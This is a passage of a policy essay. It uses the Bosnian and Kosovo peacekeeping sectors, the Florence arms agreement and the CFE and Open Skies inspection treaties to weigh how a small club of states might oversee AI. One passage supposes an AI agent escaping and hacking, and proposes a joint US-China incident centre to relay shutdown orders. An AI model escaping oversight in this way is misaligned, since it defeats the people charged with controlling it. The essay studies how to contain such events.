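But the number of pairs matters much more under some forms of oversight than under others. If members inspect one another, a club of twenty needs 380 sets of visits, two for each pair. If only three members host frontier developers, and each of those three is inspected by the other nineteen, the number drops to 57. If all the members deal with a joint body instead, there are only twenty relationships. Counting pairs also gives each one equal weight, although an arrangement between Belgium and the Netherlands would be trivial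 next to one between Washington and Beijing. And it leaves out bargaining inside a member such as the EU, whose 27 governments form 351 pairs of their own.

The compute column has gaps too. It gives no credit to a state that makes chips but runs few of them, and it would leave out any secret data centre. It is also still unclear how to count American companies' data centres abroad.

The most serious omission is what happens when a member cheats. Jervis argues that cooperation of this kind needs more than two major states. If one member exploits another, the rest can help the victim, or at least avoid making things worse, so each member can risk trusting the others. He suggests that the lack of such support may have contributed to the quick collapse of cooperation after 1945, when only two superpowers were left. In a group of two, a cheated government has no other member to turn to, so its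 only real choices are to tolerate the cheating or start racing again.

Adding just any three members would not fix this. If the United States and China brought in the EU, Britain and Japan, China would see the other four as allies of one another. Kahler observes that states that depend on the United States for their security have found it difficult to depart from its hardening line on China. The added members can serve as a safety net only if both rivals expect to be able to rely on them. India runs little of the world's AI compute, but it might be more useful to such a group than another American ally, provided that both Washington and Beijing believed it would act against either of them.

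Two members therefore seem too few, even though they cover nearly all the compute. About five seems more promising, if the extra members include some that control chip supplies and some that neither rival can count on for support. It would be hard to find five that meet both conditions.

### The states left outside

Even a well-chosen club of five would exclude almost every state. Ryan objects that the excluded states would bear the risks without any say in the rules. A biological weapon designed with an AI's help would threaten people whatever their government's alliances, and poorer countries often have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a surge of patients. He is criticising Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies, but the objection applies equally to a club of rivals. Haass and Kupchan concede that their own proposed concert would sacrifice representation for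 efficacy.

Ryan also argues that exclusion makes oversight less effective, because inspectors need to see the places where the risks are, and those may not be the places members already trust. He is right if dangerous development spreads. But while most of it stays in two countries, inspecting those two is more urgent, and a worldwide body that neither admitted would see very little.

The complaint about having no say in the rules does not depend on where the data centres are. The Tribune warns that talks between Washington and Beijing about stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone else. It urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers settle those terms and present them as fact. Many governments want to be involved, including the twenty whose leaders signed a call in September for control of frontier models.

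Defenders of a small club can reply that it need not stay small. The founders could publish membership criteria and admit any state that met them. The Concert of Europe is an encouraging precedent. Mueller says the four victors soon recognised the danger of leaving France dissatisfied and isolated, and in 1818, three years after Waterloo, they admitted it to the Concert.

However, France was a great power that could have wrecked the settlement, so the four had a strong reason to admit it. Most states outside an AI club would lack that power. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is probably a closer comparison. Seven states founded it in the 1970s to control exports of nuclear technology, and it later grew to more than forty members. It published the factors that members consider when a state applies, but it admits new members only by consensus, so those factors do little for an applicant that any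 one member opposes. When India applied in 2016, China objected and the group did not admit India.

The choice of criteria also affects the club's size. If a state must host a frontier developer or a great deal of compute to qualify, most countries will never get in, and a few may build up their AI industry partly to win a seat, adding to the racing the club is meant to reduce. A country with no large data centres gives up almost nothing by accepting obligations such as opening its data centres to inspection. If that were enough to qualify, the club would soon have a hundred members and the problems of size its founders wanted to avoid.

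So the reply works only for states that have something the members need, such as the Netherlands or the United Arab Emirates, and not for countries that are merely exposed to the danger. Even the states it works for would join under definitions that others had written.

A better reply would protect states outside the club without making them members. They could have a right to prompt warning when an incident affects them, access to the records they need to repair the damage, and a hearing before the members adopt a standard. Haass and Kupchan's concert goes a little way in this direction, since regional organisations from Africa, the Arab world, Southeast Asia and the Americas would keep permanent delegations at its headquarters and join discussions about their regions. An AI club could borrow that arrangement. It could also adapt the promise in the Greek treaty, with members agreeing not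 to use inspections or safety standards to win markets for their own companies.

Outsiders would still have no vote, and members could ignore what they heard. But a right to prompt warning would have helped Australia more in June than membership in a club that had no duty to warn anyone.

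## Military sectors in Bosnia and Kosovo and the refused missile-defence zones

In 1994 the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Germany formed the Contact Group to end the war in Bosnia, a former Yugoslav republic. Muslims (also known as Bosniaks), Serbs and Croats had been fighting over Bosnia since 1992. After the war, the five governments and others divided peacekeeping by area and by task, first in Bosnia and then in Kosovo. In 2010 Russia offered NATO a similar division for shooting down missiles over Europe, and NATO refused.

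### The Contact Group

The European Union and the United Nations had been running a much wider peace conference from Geneva since 1992. *The Contact Group and Its Impact on the European Institutional Structure* (Schwegmann, 2000) traces the Contact Group to David Owen, the EU's negotiator, who had concluded that the conference was failing and that there would be no progress without the United States and Russia. In February 1994 Russia had persuaded the Bosnian Serbs to pull heavy weapons back from around Sarajevo, and in March the United States had persuaded the Muslims and Croats to stop fighting each other and form a federation. But the Americans did not want to negotiate with all twelve EU governments, or with a delegation led by Greece, which held the EU presidency and disagreed with them about Yugoslavia.

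The group met whenever its members saw a need, the host chaired, and every decision required consensus. Members divided the job of persuading the parties according to their influence, so Russia worked on the Serbs, the United States on the Muslims and Germany on the Croats.

The Contact Group agreed on a map within about ten weeks. The Muslim-Croat federation would get 51% of Bosnia and the Serbs 49%, so the Serbs would have to give up about a third of the land they held. Earlier mediators had worked out their plans with the warring parties, but the Contact Group presented its plan as a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with rewards for acceptance and penalties for refusal. Hina, the Croatian news agency, reported that the parties had two weeks to consider it. The Bosnian Serb leaders refused the plan and then held a referendum, in which 97% of voters also rejected it.

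The members now had to impose the penalties, and they could not agree on any that would work. The United States wanted to bomb Serb forces and let the Muslims buy arms, but Britain and France had peacekeepers within reach of Serb retaliation. Daalder (2016), who worked on Bosnia in the Clinton White House, writes that the European allies would back air strikes only if American soldiers shared the danger, which Clinton consistently refused. In late 1994, when Serb forces attacked the town of Bihac, London and Paris warned that they would pull out of Bosnia if Washington insisted on bombing. The disagreement lasted until the summer of 1995. As its defenders would predict, the small club had agreed quickly on what it wanted, but it needed another year to agree on how to get it.

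Carl Bildt, who succeeded Owen, is harsher in *Bosnia to War, to Dayton, and to Its Slow Peace* (2021). He calls the 1994 proposal a peace plan "in name only", because the members disagreed too much to attach a political structure to the map. That is slightly unfair, since Schwegmann lists several constitutional principles that came with the proposal. Bildt also blames the length of the war more on divisions among the outside powers than on divisions inside Bosnia. Nobody can test that claim, but the warring parties could see that the outside powers had not agreed to back their threats with force.

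States outside the group complained from the start. The Netherlands had soldiers in Bosnia and feared that the group would decide on air strikes without consulting it. Italy also complained. According to Schwegmann, it threatened in 1996 to keep American stealth bombers off its air bases, and the group let Italy join. The Dutch had taken on more of the risk in Bosnia but had nothing comparable to withhold.

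The group also chose its own responsibilities, since an informal club has no duty to act when its members disagree about a danger. When order collapsed in Albania in 1997, the members disagreed about how serious it was and did nothing together, so Italy and other willing states sent their own force.

### Sectors and tasks in Bosnia

In 1995, Croat and Bosnian government offensives took much land from the Serbs, and NATO bombed Serb positions. In November, the parties negotiated a peace at an American air base near Dayton, Ohio, that kept the 51:49 split. The local parties had more say than in 1994, although the Bosnian Serbs had to let President Slobodan Milosevic of Serbia negotiate for them.

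The NATO-led Implementation Force (IFOR) then deployed 60,000 soldiers to separate the armies. It divided Bosnia into three sectors, each under a multinational division. An American general commanded the division in the north, a British general the south-west and a French general the south-east. According to *Organization and command structure* (1996), all three reported to one commander of land forces, and through him to NATO's supreme commander in Europe. Someone above the three generals therefore had the authority to decide who would handle a problem that crossed a sector boundary.

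Russia wanted to take part in IFOR but did not want NATO to command its soldiers. The American Joint Staff's *Russian Participation in IFOR* (1995), a secret paper since declassified, considered two solutions. Russian units could serve inside the American, British or French areas, or Russia could have its own area. The Joint Staff wanted NATO to have operational control either way. It preferred the first solution and called a separate area the "most risky operationally" because the command relationship might run into trouble once the troops were there.

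The two defence ministers met four times in three months and made little progress. In October 1995 Moscow sent General Leontiy Shevtsov and five other people to NATO's military headquarters in Belgium to work on the problem every day. In *Russian Participation in Bosnia-Herzegovina*, Shevtsov recalls people telling him that the two sides would quarrel within a week. Instead they agreed on an arrangement, which a NATO brochure describes. NATO's supreme commander gave his instructions to Shevtsov, who became his deputy for Russian forces, and Shevtsov passed them to the Russian brigade. For daily operations the brigade came under the tactical control of the American general in the northern sector. Russian soldiers could serve without "technically taking orders from a NATO commander", as RFE/RL put it. Moscow also kept the final say on important issues, which Shevtsov told The Independent would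 still go there.

The Russian brigade was small, with about 1,500 soldiers and an area of some 1,750 square kilometres, roughly 3% of the country. According to DVIDS's *Russian Troops Will Serve in Stabilization Force* (1996), the two armies patrolled together because some officials doubted that Russians and Americans would be equally fair to Serbs and Muslims. About 30 Americans lived at the brigade's headquarters, and about a dozen Russians lived at the American headquarters. If the Russians had stopped doing their job, the Americans would have known within hours and could have covered the area themselves.

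Both sides called the arrangement a success. Shevtsov and the American supreme commander, General George Joulwan, each wrote a warm foreword to the Foreign Military Studies Office's *Lessons and Conclusions on the Execution of IFOR Operations* (2000), a joint work by American and Russian researchers. But the two generals were assessing their own work, and it was easier than it might have been. Bildt says the separation of the armies went smoothly. Moscow also had little reason to give the brigade an order that contradicted NATO's.

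On the civilian side, governments divided the work by function:

- The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which includes nearly every European state as well as the United States and Canada, ran elections and monitored human rights and arms control.
- The UN looked after refugees and sent an international police force.
- The World Bank, the EU and others paid for reconstruction.
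- A High Representative was supposed to coordinate all of them, but had no authority over any.

Schwegmann and Bildt, who was the first High Representative, both attribute the weakness of the job to the American military, which feared civilian interference with NATO's command. During the war the UN and NATO had each needed the other's consent for air strikes, and the Americans did not want to repeat that arrangement. The peace agreement has 14 pages on military matters and little more than one on the High Representative's work. Bildt had an interest in saying he lacked power, but Richard Holbrooke, the chief American negotiator, later called the result "absurd".

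The division of tasks among specialists in 1995 had left no one with overall authority. In 1997 the governments supervising the peace declared that the High Representative could make binding decisions, including imposing laws and removing elected officials. Bildt considers the legal basis for this power extremely doubtful. Successive High Representatives made 1,049 such decisions. Reforms sped up, but Bildt thinks Bosnian politicians learned to lobby the High Representative instead of compromising with one another. The High Representative also had no means of enforcing a decision if Bosnians stopped accepting it.

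### The Florence agreement on arms

Dayton also required the former enemies to negotiate limits on their weapons. The agreement they signed in Florence on 14 June 1996 covered tanks, other armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Many of its definitions came from the 1990 CFE Treaty, which limited the same weapons across Europe.

The OSCE's *Article IV* gives the approximate limits as percentages of the weapons that Yugoslavia, by then only Serbia and Montenegro, held in 1996. Yugoslavia could keep 75% of that number, and Croatia and Bosnia could each have 30%. Bosnia's 30% was divided into 20% for the Muslim-Croat federation and 10% for the Serb entity.

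The parties destroyed or otherwise gave up 6,580 heavy weapons by the deadline of 1 November 1997. When the OSCE announced that they had met their limits, it counted 185 inspections since August 1996. The parties inspected one another with the help of almost 1,300 assistants lent by other OSCE states over the years, and a representative of the OSCE's chair checked the parties' data and settled ambiguities.

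On 4 December 2014, Bosnia, Croatia, Montenegro and Serbia took over full responsibility for the agreement. By then, according to the OSCE, they had destroyed 10,069 heavy weapons and undergone more than 700 inspections. The Croatian Foreign Ministry's *The Agreement on Sub-Regional Arms Control* (2021) puts the totals after 25 years at 10,292 weapons and 776 inspections, plus 129 inspections of the reductions themselves. The four states continued to inspect one another after outside supervision ended. Inspections stopped for the first time in 2020, because of Covid.

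The agreement's own contribution to peace is harder to judge, because foreign troops and the hope of joining the EU may also have kept governments in the region from fighting. Almost two thirds of the destruction took place in the first 17 months, when tens of thousands of NATO-led troops were in Bosnia, and foreign troops stayed long afterwards. But the inspections let each army confirm that its neighbours were not rearming, and foreign troops in Bosnia could not have checked this in Serbia or Croatia.

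### Kosovo and the airport

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with an Albanian majority. In 1998 and 1999 the Contact Group tried to stop Serbian forces from attacking Albanian rebels and civilians there. Russia would not accept NATO air strikes without a resolution from the UN Security Council, where it had a veto. When peace talks failed in March 1999, the Western members chose air strikes over unity with Russia, and NATO started bombing. The Contact Group stopped meeting officially, and its functions moved to the G8, the group of leading industrial countries that then included Russia.

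Milosevic gave in that June. His agreement with NATO, which the United Nations (1999) circulated, barred his forces from returning to Kosovo without the consent of the commander of KFOR, the new NATO-led force. NATO had divided the province into five sectors, under Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the United States. Russia demanded a sixth, outside NATO's command. NATO governments feared that a Russian sector in the north, where many Serbs lived, would lead to Kosovo's partition. The Jamestown Foundation reported that Russia was offered a zone inside another country's sector as a compromise, but objected because its troops would still be subordinate to a NATO member.

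Without waiting for an agreement, Russia sent about 200 paratroopers to Pristina, Kosovo's capital, where they took over the airport early on 12 June, before NATO's troops arrived. They had driven from Bosnia, where they were serving in the NATO-led force under the arrangement that Shevtsov had negotiated. General Wesley Clark, by then NATO's supreme commander, wanted to block the runways to stop Russian reinforcements. Michael Jackson, the British general commanding KFOR, refused because he thought it might start a war with Russia, and London supported him. Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria denied Russia the use of their airspace, so it could not easily reinforce the paratroopers.

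The standoff at Pristina airport is the best test of the Bosnian command model, and the result is not encouraging. NATO controlled the Russian troops only until Moscow wanted something else. Even within NATO, a government could back a general who refused an order. A common command among sovereign states therefore depends on each state's continued consent.

The two defence ministers settled the dispute in Helsinki on 18 June, and Russia got no sector. According to DVIDS's *U.S.-Russia Agree on Kosovo Role*, about 3,600 Russians would serve under NATO's tactical command, including up to 2,850 in five battalions spread across the American, German and French sectors. Russia kept a share in running the airport, and a Russian general would pass on orders to Russian soldiers. The American defence secretary, William Cohen, said that the deal "preserves the unity of command", according to the U.S.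 State Department's *Transcript* (1999). The Irish Times' *Russia fails to get its own sector under deal with US* reported that his Russian counterpart, Igor Sergeyev, said the contingent would remain under complete Russian control. Both ministers could therefore present the deal at home as a success. The arrangement lasted until Russia withdrew its peacekeepers from the Balkans in 2003.

### The missile-defence zones

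In November 2010, Russian President Dmitry Medvedev met NATO's leaders in Lisbon and proposed what he called "sectoral" missile defence. Dmitry Rogozin, his ambassador to NATO, gave reporters an example, which Fred Weir reported in the Christian Science Monitor. Russia would shoot down a missile flying over its territory towards the United States, and the Americans would shoot down one flying over their zone towards Russia.

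The details remained vague. An official quoted in SpaceWar's *Medvedev wants missile defence carve up of Europe* would not say whether Russia's zone would stop at its own borders or include other former Soviet states, three of which belonged to NATO. In SpaceWar's *Russia made no missile defence offer to NATO*, Rogozin denied that Medvedev had made any concrete proposal. But he also told a Russian website, in remarks reposted by the Atlantic Council, that the plan roughly meant keeping missile defences out of the region's interior, which would have restricted the shield NATO was planning to build there.

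NATO's main reason for refusing the zones was that its members have promised to defend one another. In an interview quoted in Russia in Global Affairs' *Epilogue on joint missile defense*, NATO's secretary general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, said this was an obligation that the alliance "cannot outsource to non-members". He assumed Russia was not ready to give up its sovereignty either. NATO wanted two separate systems that exchanged information. According to NATO, the two sides agreed at Lisbon to assess missile threats together, to resume their cooperation on theatre missile defence, which protects troops in the field, and to study broader cooperation.

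An article from the International Relations and Security Network suggested that NATO might accept missile-defence zones as long as it could still deploy its own radars and interceptors against longer-range missiles. Russia's zone would then have been an extra layer of protection. But under the version of the plan that Rogozin described, NATO would have relied on Russia to fire, and would have had almost no time during a missile's flight to correct a Russian mistake or change of mind.

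### Why some divisions worked

| Arrangement | Command | If the partner failed | Enforcement on the spot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French sectors in Bosnia | One NATO chain | NATO could move troops from the next sector | 60,000 soldiers | Worked |
| Russian brigade in Bosnia | NATO, through a Russian deputy | The American division could cover a small area | The same force, with joint patrols | Worked until Moscow sent some of the troops to Pristina |
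| Separate Russian sector in Kosovo | Russian | Kosovo might have split in two | Russian troops only | NATO refused |
| Russian battalions in other countries' sectors in Kosovo | NATO for tactics, Moscow for the rest | Neighbouring units could step in | More than 40,000 soldiers | Lasted until 2003 |
| Missile-defence zones | Separate | A missile could hit a city | None by NATO in Russia's zone | NATO refused |

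The divisions that worked had a common command, a partner whose failure the others could make up for, and enough force on the ground to make the local parties comply. Russia's missile plan had none of these, so it is hard to say which mattered most. NATO may also have had other reasons to refuse the plan, since Russia had fought a war with Georgia only two years before Lisbon and NATO already had a plan for its own shield. NATO also refused Russia a sector in Kosovo, even though Russian troops could have enforced the peace there and a failure would have done less harm than a missile strike on a city. This suggests, if weakly, that command mattered in its own right.

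The diplomats and soldiers in these cases were not thinking about AI, and applying their experience to it is a matter of inference.

The United States and its allies could probably create a common command for some AI emergencies, because they have commanded troops together for decades. The United States and China have nothing like NATO to build on, and neither would let the other give orders to its companies. They could, however, copy Shevtsov's role by putting American and Chinese officials together in a joint centre for AI incidents. If the officials agreed that an agent had escaped, the Chinese official would relay the shutdown request to Beijing, which would give the data centre the order in its own name. The relay would take time, which matters more with a fast-moving hacking agent than with a patrol in Bosnia. As at Pristina, the arrangement would work only while both governments wanted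 it to.

How much harm a partner's failure does depends on the task. If one state miscounts a shipment of chips, another can count them again when they reach a data centre. If its testers miss a dangerous ability, another state's testers may find it before release. But nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. States could therefore delegate to one another the tasks where mistakes can be corrected, and insist on a second check for the rest.

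NATO could reject Russia's proposed zone and build its own interceptors, an option that governments worried about AI mostly lack. Better cyber defences would help, but no government can build a defence that reliably stops every attack by a foreign model. Each government therefore already depends on how well other states oversee their developers, even if it signs no agreement with them. NATO had good reason to refuse the missile partnership because a failure would have been so harmful. Where a failure of AI oversight would be just as harmful, a government has reason to demand inspection of its partner instead, because refusing the partnership would not reduce the danger.

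Governments can enforce rules on companies within their borders. American officials could close a data centre in Virginia, and Chinese officials could close one in Guizhou, if their laws allowed it. But no one can enforce rules on the two governments themselves. The Contact Group drew a map for Bosnia and eventually sent soldiers to uphold it, but none of its members accepted foreign troops or new limits at home as part of the deal. An AI club of the major powers would have to oversee its own members, which is much harder to agree to. It would resemble the Contact Group more closely in its dealings with smaller countries that host large data centres, since it could threaten to cut off their supply of chips.

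The Florence agreement comes closer to what the United States and China would need, because its parties accepted limits on their own weapons and let their recent enemies check them. They also had help that two superpowers would not have. Outsiders pressed them to negotiate, supplied the inspectors' assistants, settled disputes over the data and kept an army nearby for years before leaving the parties to run the agreement themselves. Experts from other countries could fairly easily replace the OSCE's assistants, but nobody could replace the army.

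## Mutual inspection under the CFE and Open Skies treaties

The Florence agreement copied a much larger treaty, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which the 16 members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed on 19 November 1990. The CFE treaty limited their heavy weapons from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and let each side send officers to count the other's. In 1992 most of the same states signed the Treaty on Open Skies, which let them photograph one another's territory from aircraft. Few rivals have opened their armed forces to each other so widely. Both treaties worked for years, but neither now binds Russia or the United States.

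### Equal limits for two blocs

NATO feared that the Soviet Union, which had far more tanks, could attack Western Europe with little warning. The CFE Treaty therefore covered five kinds of weapon that an army needs for a fast offensive, and each bloc had the same limits. A Romanian news report, Antena 3's *Zelenski suspendă prevederile tratatului internațional din 1996 care limita numărul de tancuri*, lists them:

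| Weapon | Limit for each bloc | Most it could keep in active units |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 16,500 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 27,300 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | No separate limit |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | No separate limit |

Equal limits required much larger cuts from the Warsaw Pact because it had more weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accepted this over his generals' objections because he wanted better relations with the West and money for reform at home.

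The treaty also limited where the weapons could be. Graef's *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* describes four concentric zones centred on Germany, each with its own limits. A special zone covered the "flanks", the border areas of Norway, Turkey and the Soviet Union. These limits prevented a bloc from massing all its tanks in one place, even if it obeyed the overall limit.

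### Declarations and quotas

Every year each state told the others how many weapons each of its units held and where. A regiment, depot or airfield with enough of these weapons counted as an "object of verification". The number of inspections that a state had to accept was a percentage of its objects, under the rules in FAS's *Protocol on Inspection*, a copy of the treaty text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. A state with 200 objects had to accept:

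- 40 inspections in the first 120 days (20%), while the other side checked the initial declarations
- 20 a year during the three years set aside for destroying weapons (10%)
- 40 in the following 120 days (20%), which FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis* explains as a check that states had really made their cuts
- 30 a year from then on (15%)

Visits to watch weapons being destroyed were in addition to these numbers. Inspectors could stay at a destruction site throughout, record each weapon's factory serial number before the work started, and check the serial numbers again at the end.

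Inspectors who visit 15% of the objects each year could easily miss a few hidden tanks, but they would probably notice if a state hid enough to win a war. If they choose at random and a state hides extra tanks at one declared base, the chance that they miss that base for five years running is 0.85^5, or about 44%. If the state spreads the tanks over ten bases, the chance that they miss all ten in a single year is 0.85^10, or about 20%.

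This arithmetic covers only the places a state has declared. Elsewhere, members could request a challenge inspection of an area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could not refuse an inspection of a declared site, but it could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area held no weapons limited by the treaty. A state could therefore refuse inspections in the places where it would be most likely to hide something, although the other side could then have pointed its satellites at the area.

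Tying the quota to a state's own declaration was also risky. FAS's *NATO's VCC*, part of an American government history of the inspections, quotes Colonel Lawrence Kelley, who ran US inspection operations in Europe, as saying that the Soviets had told negotiators to expect about 1,500 objects but declared only about 900 in November 1990. With the quota at 20%, this cut the number of inspections in the first 120 days from 300 to 180. The Americans reduced their planned inspection force from 16 teams to eight.

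Some of the change was real, because Moscow had moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. It also transferred some army units to the navy and claimed that their weapons no longer counted. The other signatories noticed at once and held up ratification until Moscow backed down in June 1991. They had strong leverage because the treaty was not yet in force and Gorbachev badly wanted it.

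### One inspection from notice to report

Suppose the Netherlands wants to inspect a Russian tank regiment. The protocol sets a timetable:

- **At least 36 hours before arrival:** the Dutch send the names of their inspectors, the airport and the time, but not the site they intend to visit. Russia acknowledges this within three hours and sends copies to every other member.
- **Arrival:** Russian escorts meet a team of up to nine inspectors and check their equipment. Cameras, binoculars, tape measures and laptops are all allowed.
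- **One to 16 hours later:** the team names the site. Russia has up to six hours to prepare it and must get the team there within nine hours, or 15 in difficult terrain.
- **At the base:** the team receives a map, picks the regiment within half an hour and hears a briefing. The Russians must explain any difference between the number of weapons there and the number they last declared.
- **Up to 48 hours on site:** the inspectors count the weapons and record their types.
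- **Before leaving:** the team hands over a written report. The Russians have an hour to add comments and countersign it.

If the two sides cannot settle a factual question during an inspection, the inspection report includes it, with photographs. Each side keeps a copy of the report, and another normally goes to the Joint Consultative Group, where members discuss disputes about the treaty.

The inspectors could not look at everything. They had a right to enter any place where limited weapons were routinely present, but their escorts could keep them out of rooms whose only doors were no more than two metres wide, too narrow for a tank. Escorts could also cover secret equipment or declare part of the base a "sensitive point". In either case, the escorts had to say whether any limited weapons were there and, if so, satisfy the inspectors that there were no more than the declared number.

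Russia might have tried to drive some tanks away during the nine hours. But if more than 15% of the declared weapons were missing, the Dutch could next go to the place where Russia said the weapons had gone.

### How NATO members shared the work

The CFE treaty gave rights and duties to individual states but left each bloc to divide its inspections among its members. NATO set up a Verification Coordinating Committee in May 1990, six months before the signing. NATO's *Verification Coordinating Committee (VCC)* describes the committee's purpose as making good use of members' resources without unwanted duplication.

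The 16 governments had to share inspections because the treaty allowed only one team at a site and, in most cases, two at a time in a country or Soviet military district. Without a schedule, their inspections would have conflicted. The United States could not have done all the inspections itself, because no state had to accept more than half of its yearly inspections from any one other state.

An American colonel, John Reppert, proposed a simple grid with the Eastern countries and the Soviet military districts along one side and three-day blocks along the other. Each government signed up for the squares it wanted, and the committee's staff negotiated when two wanted the same one. This took a lot of negotiating, according to FAS, because most members wanted to inspect Russia and far fewer were interested in the smaller countries. The committee made all its decisions by consensus.

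The results went into a shared database called VERITY, so a Danish officer could use what a Belgian team had seen, and Denmark did not need to send its own team to the same regiment. This was a modest division of labor by function within one side of the treaty. National teams did the inspecting, a joint committee handled the schedule and the data, and each government decided for itself whether Moscow was complying. The arrangement depended on trust that NATO members had built over forty years.

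In January 1993, NATO began inviting its former enemies to join inspection teams, take training courses and use data from VERITY. According to NATO, mixed teams carried out almost 200 inspections in the next 18 months. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved by then and the Eastern countries had no committee of their own to share the work, so a Polish officer could learn more about the Russian army by working with NATO than with his country's former allies.

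NATO reported that members made about 450 inspections between July and November 1992, when they were checking the first declarations, and had made more than 3,500 by May 2003. NATO's *Conventional arms control* now puts the total at almost 6,000. Graef puts the number of weapons destroyed at more than 70,000 and notes that estimates start at 50,000, depending on the period they cover, while NATO credits the treaty with over 100,000. Even the lowest estimate is about five times the number of weapons that the Florence agreement removed.

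### Open Skies and the Vienna Document

The Open Skies Treaty came into force in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. It set no limits on weapons. Each member had to accept a yearly quota of observation flights, and could make no more flights than it had to accept. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France and Britain had 12 each, and Portugal had two.

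Under the Open Skies treaty, a state gave 72 hours' notice before its team arrived and handed over its flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. It could fly over any part of the other country, including military bases. The host could ask for changes for flight safety, but not to protect a secret. Members had agreed in advance on the types of sensor and how much detail they could show. The cameras could pick out objects about 30 centimetres across, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Experts from the other members examined each aircraft before its first mission, and officers from the observed country flew on board to make sure that nobody used other sensors. The host could also insist on providing the plane.

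The observing and observed countries both received the images from each Open Skies flight, and any other member could buy a copy. NATO puts the total at more than 1,500 flights. The United States and Russia already had better pictures from their satellites, so the treaty mattered most to countries without any. It also gave all members evidence they could discuss openly without revealing what a spy satellite could see. In *A Framework for Arms Control*, Richter (2021), a retired German colonel, calls the treaty an excellent extra means of checking other agreements and thinks it proved its value during the Ukraine crisis that began in 2014.

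The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990, is looser because it binds governments politically but not legally. It applies to every state in the OSCE. These states exchange data on their forces every year and accept a small number of inspections. The 2011 version also requires 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops. But a government that orders a surprise exercise need only announce it when the troops begin to move, which leaves a large loophole for a government planning a surprise attack.

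### How the treaties fell apart

The CFE Treaty was out of date before it came fully into force. By the end of 1991 the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The new states divided the Soviet share of the weapons in 1992, with 6,400 tanks going to Russia and 4,080 to Ukraine, but the bloc limits remained.

Trouble began with the flank limits, which were meant to keep Soviet forces away from Norway and Turkey but now restricted where Russia and Ukraine could keep weapons inside their own borders. Russia exceeded its limits in the south while it was fighting in Chechnya, and in 1996 the members agreed to redraw the flank zone without changing the numerical limits. In September 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky suspended this compromise for Ukraine, where it had capped tanks in the Odesa region at 400.

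NATO enlargement was harder to accommodate. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined the alliance in 1999, but the treaty still counted their tanks on the Eastern side. The Baltic states had left the treaty's framework in 1991, so they joined NATO in 2004 under no treaty limits.

The members negotiated a solution in the form of an adapted treaty, signed in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced the blocs' ceilings with separate ones for each country and allowed other European states to join. It also required a government's consent before another state could station troops on its territory. At the same summit, Russia promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and to reduce those in Georgia.

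Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the adapted treaty by 2004. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia had kept its promises about Georgia and Moldova. Russia withdrew some forces but left others in their breakaway regions. It argued that the promises were political, had no legal connection with the treaty, and depended partly on local authorities it did not control.

In June 2007 Russia presented six demands, including approval of the adapted treaty and lower limits for NATO. The other members did not accept them, and in December Russia stopped sending detailed data and receiving inspectors. NATO countries kept fulfilling their obligations to Russia until November 2011. After that, they continued to apply the treaty among themselves and with the remaining members. Russia's withdrawal took effect on 7 November 2023, and NATO announced the same day that its members would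 suspend the treaty. According to Graef, Poland did so at once, the United States in early December and Germany in April 2024.

The dispute over Georgia also affected Open Skies. The treaty barred flights within ten kilometres of the border of any non-member state. After its 2008 war with Georgia, Russia recognised two breakaway regions, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, as independent states and closed a ten-kilometre strip beside them to flights. Most members regarded the regions as Georgian and the closure as a violation. Russia also restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, and the United States responded with its own restrictions.

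The Trump administration withdrew the United States from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, although its European allies wanted it to stay. American officials cited Russia's violations and also suspected Russia of using the flights to choose targets for precision missiles. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass images to the United States. They refused, and Russia left in December 2021.

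The Vienna Document remains in place, but Russia has stopped following it. In 2019 the NATO countries and others proposed to modernise it, but Russia showed no interest. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activities to demand an explanation for the Russian troops near its border. Russia did not give one, and it invaded that month.

### Detection, limits or politics

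Russia and NATO explain the collapse differently. In its notice of withdrawal from the CFE Treaty, Russia blamed NATO's growth, the failure to ratify the adapted version, and weapons deliveries (presumably to Ukraine). Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov also cited Finland's entry into NATO and the prospect of American troops there. NATO blames Russia's forces in Georgia and Moldova, its years of selective compliance, and its attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022.

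Russia is right that the old limits made little sense after 1999. But most NATO members had cut their armies far below those limits by 2007, so the West was not using them to build up its forces. Russia could also have kept sharing data, inspecting and accepting inspections while it argued for better limits, just as NATO members kept to their side of the arrangement until 2011.

NATO's refusal to ratify the adapted treaty was also a choice, and a risky one. The German foreign ministry warned in its report for 2002 that the alliance might lose an agreement that mattered to the whole continent over a minor issue. The issue was not minor for Georgia or Moldova, which had Russian troops on their territory without their governments' consent. The adapted treaty was supposed to guarantee that foreign troops had such consent, so ratifying it under those conditions would have undermined one of its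 main rules. Ratification might have kept Russia in the treaty for a few more years, but it is hard to believe that the treaty would have survived the invasion of Ukraine.

Poor detection is the least convincing of the three possible causes. Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty, and everyone knew when the inspections stopped. In the winter of 2021–22, Western governments watched the Russian army gather around Ukraine and warned about it for months. However, these cases don't show that the inspectors would have caught a determined cheat. While inspections were running, Russia could hardly afford the army it had, so it had little reason to hide more tanks.

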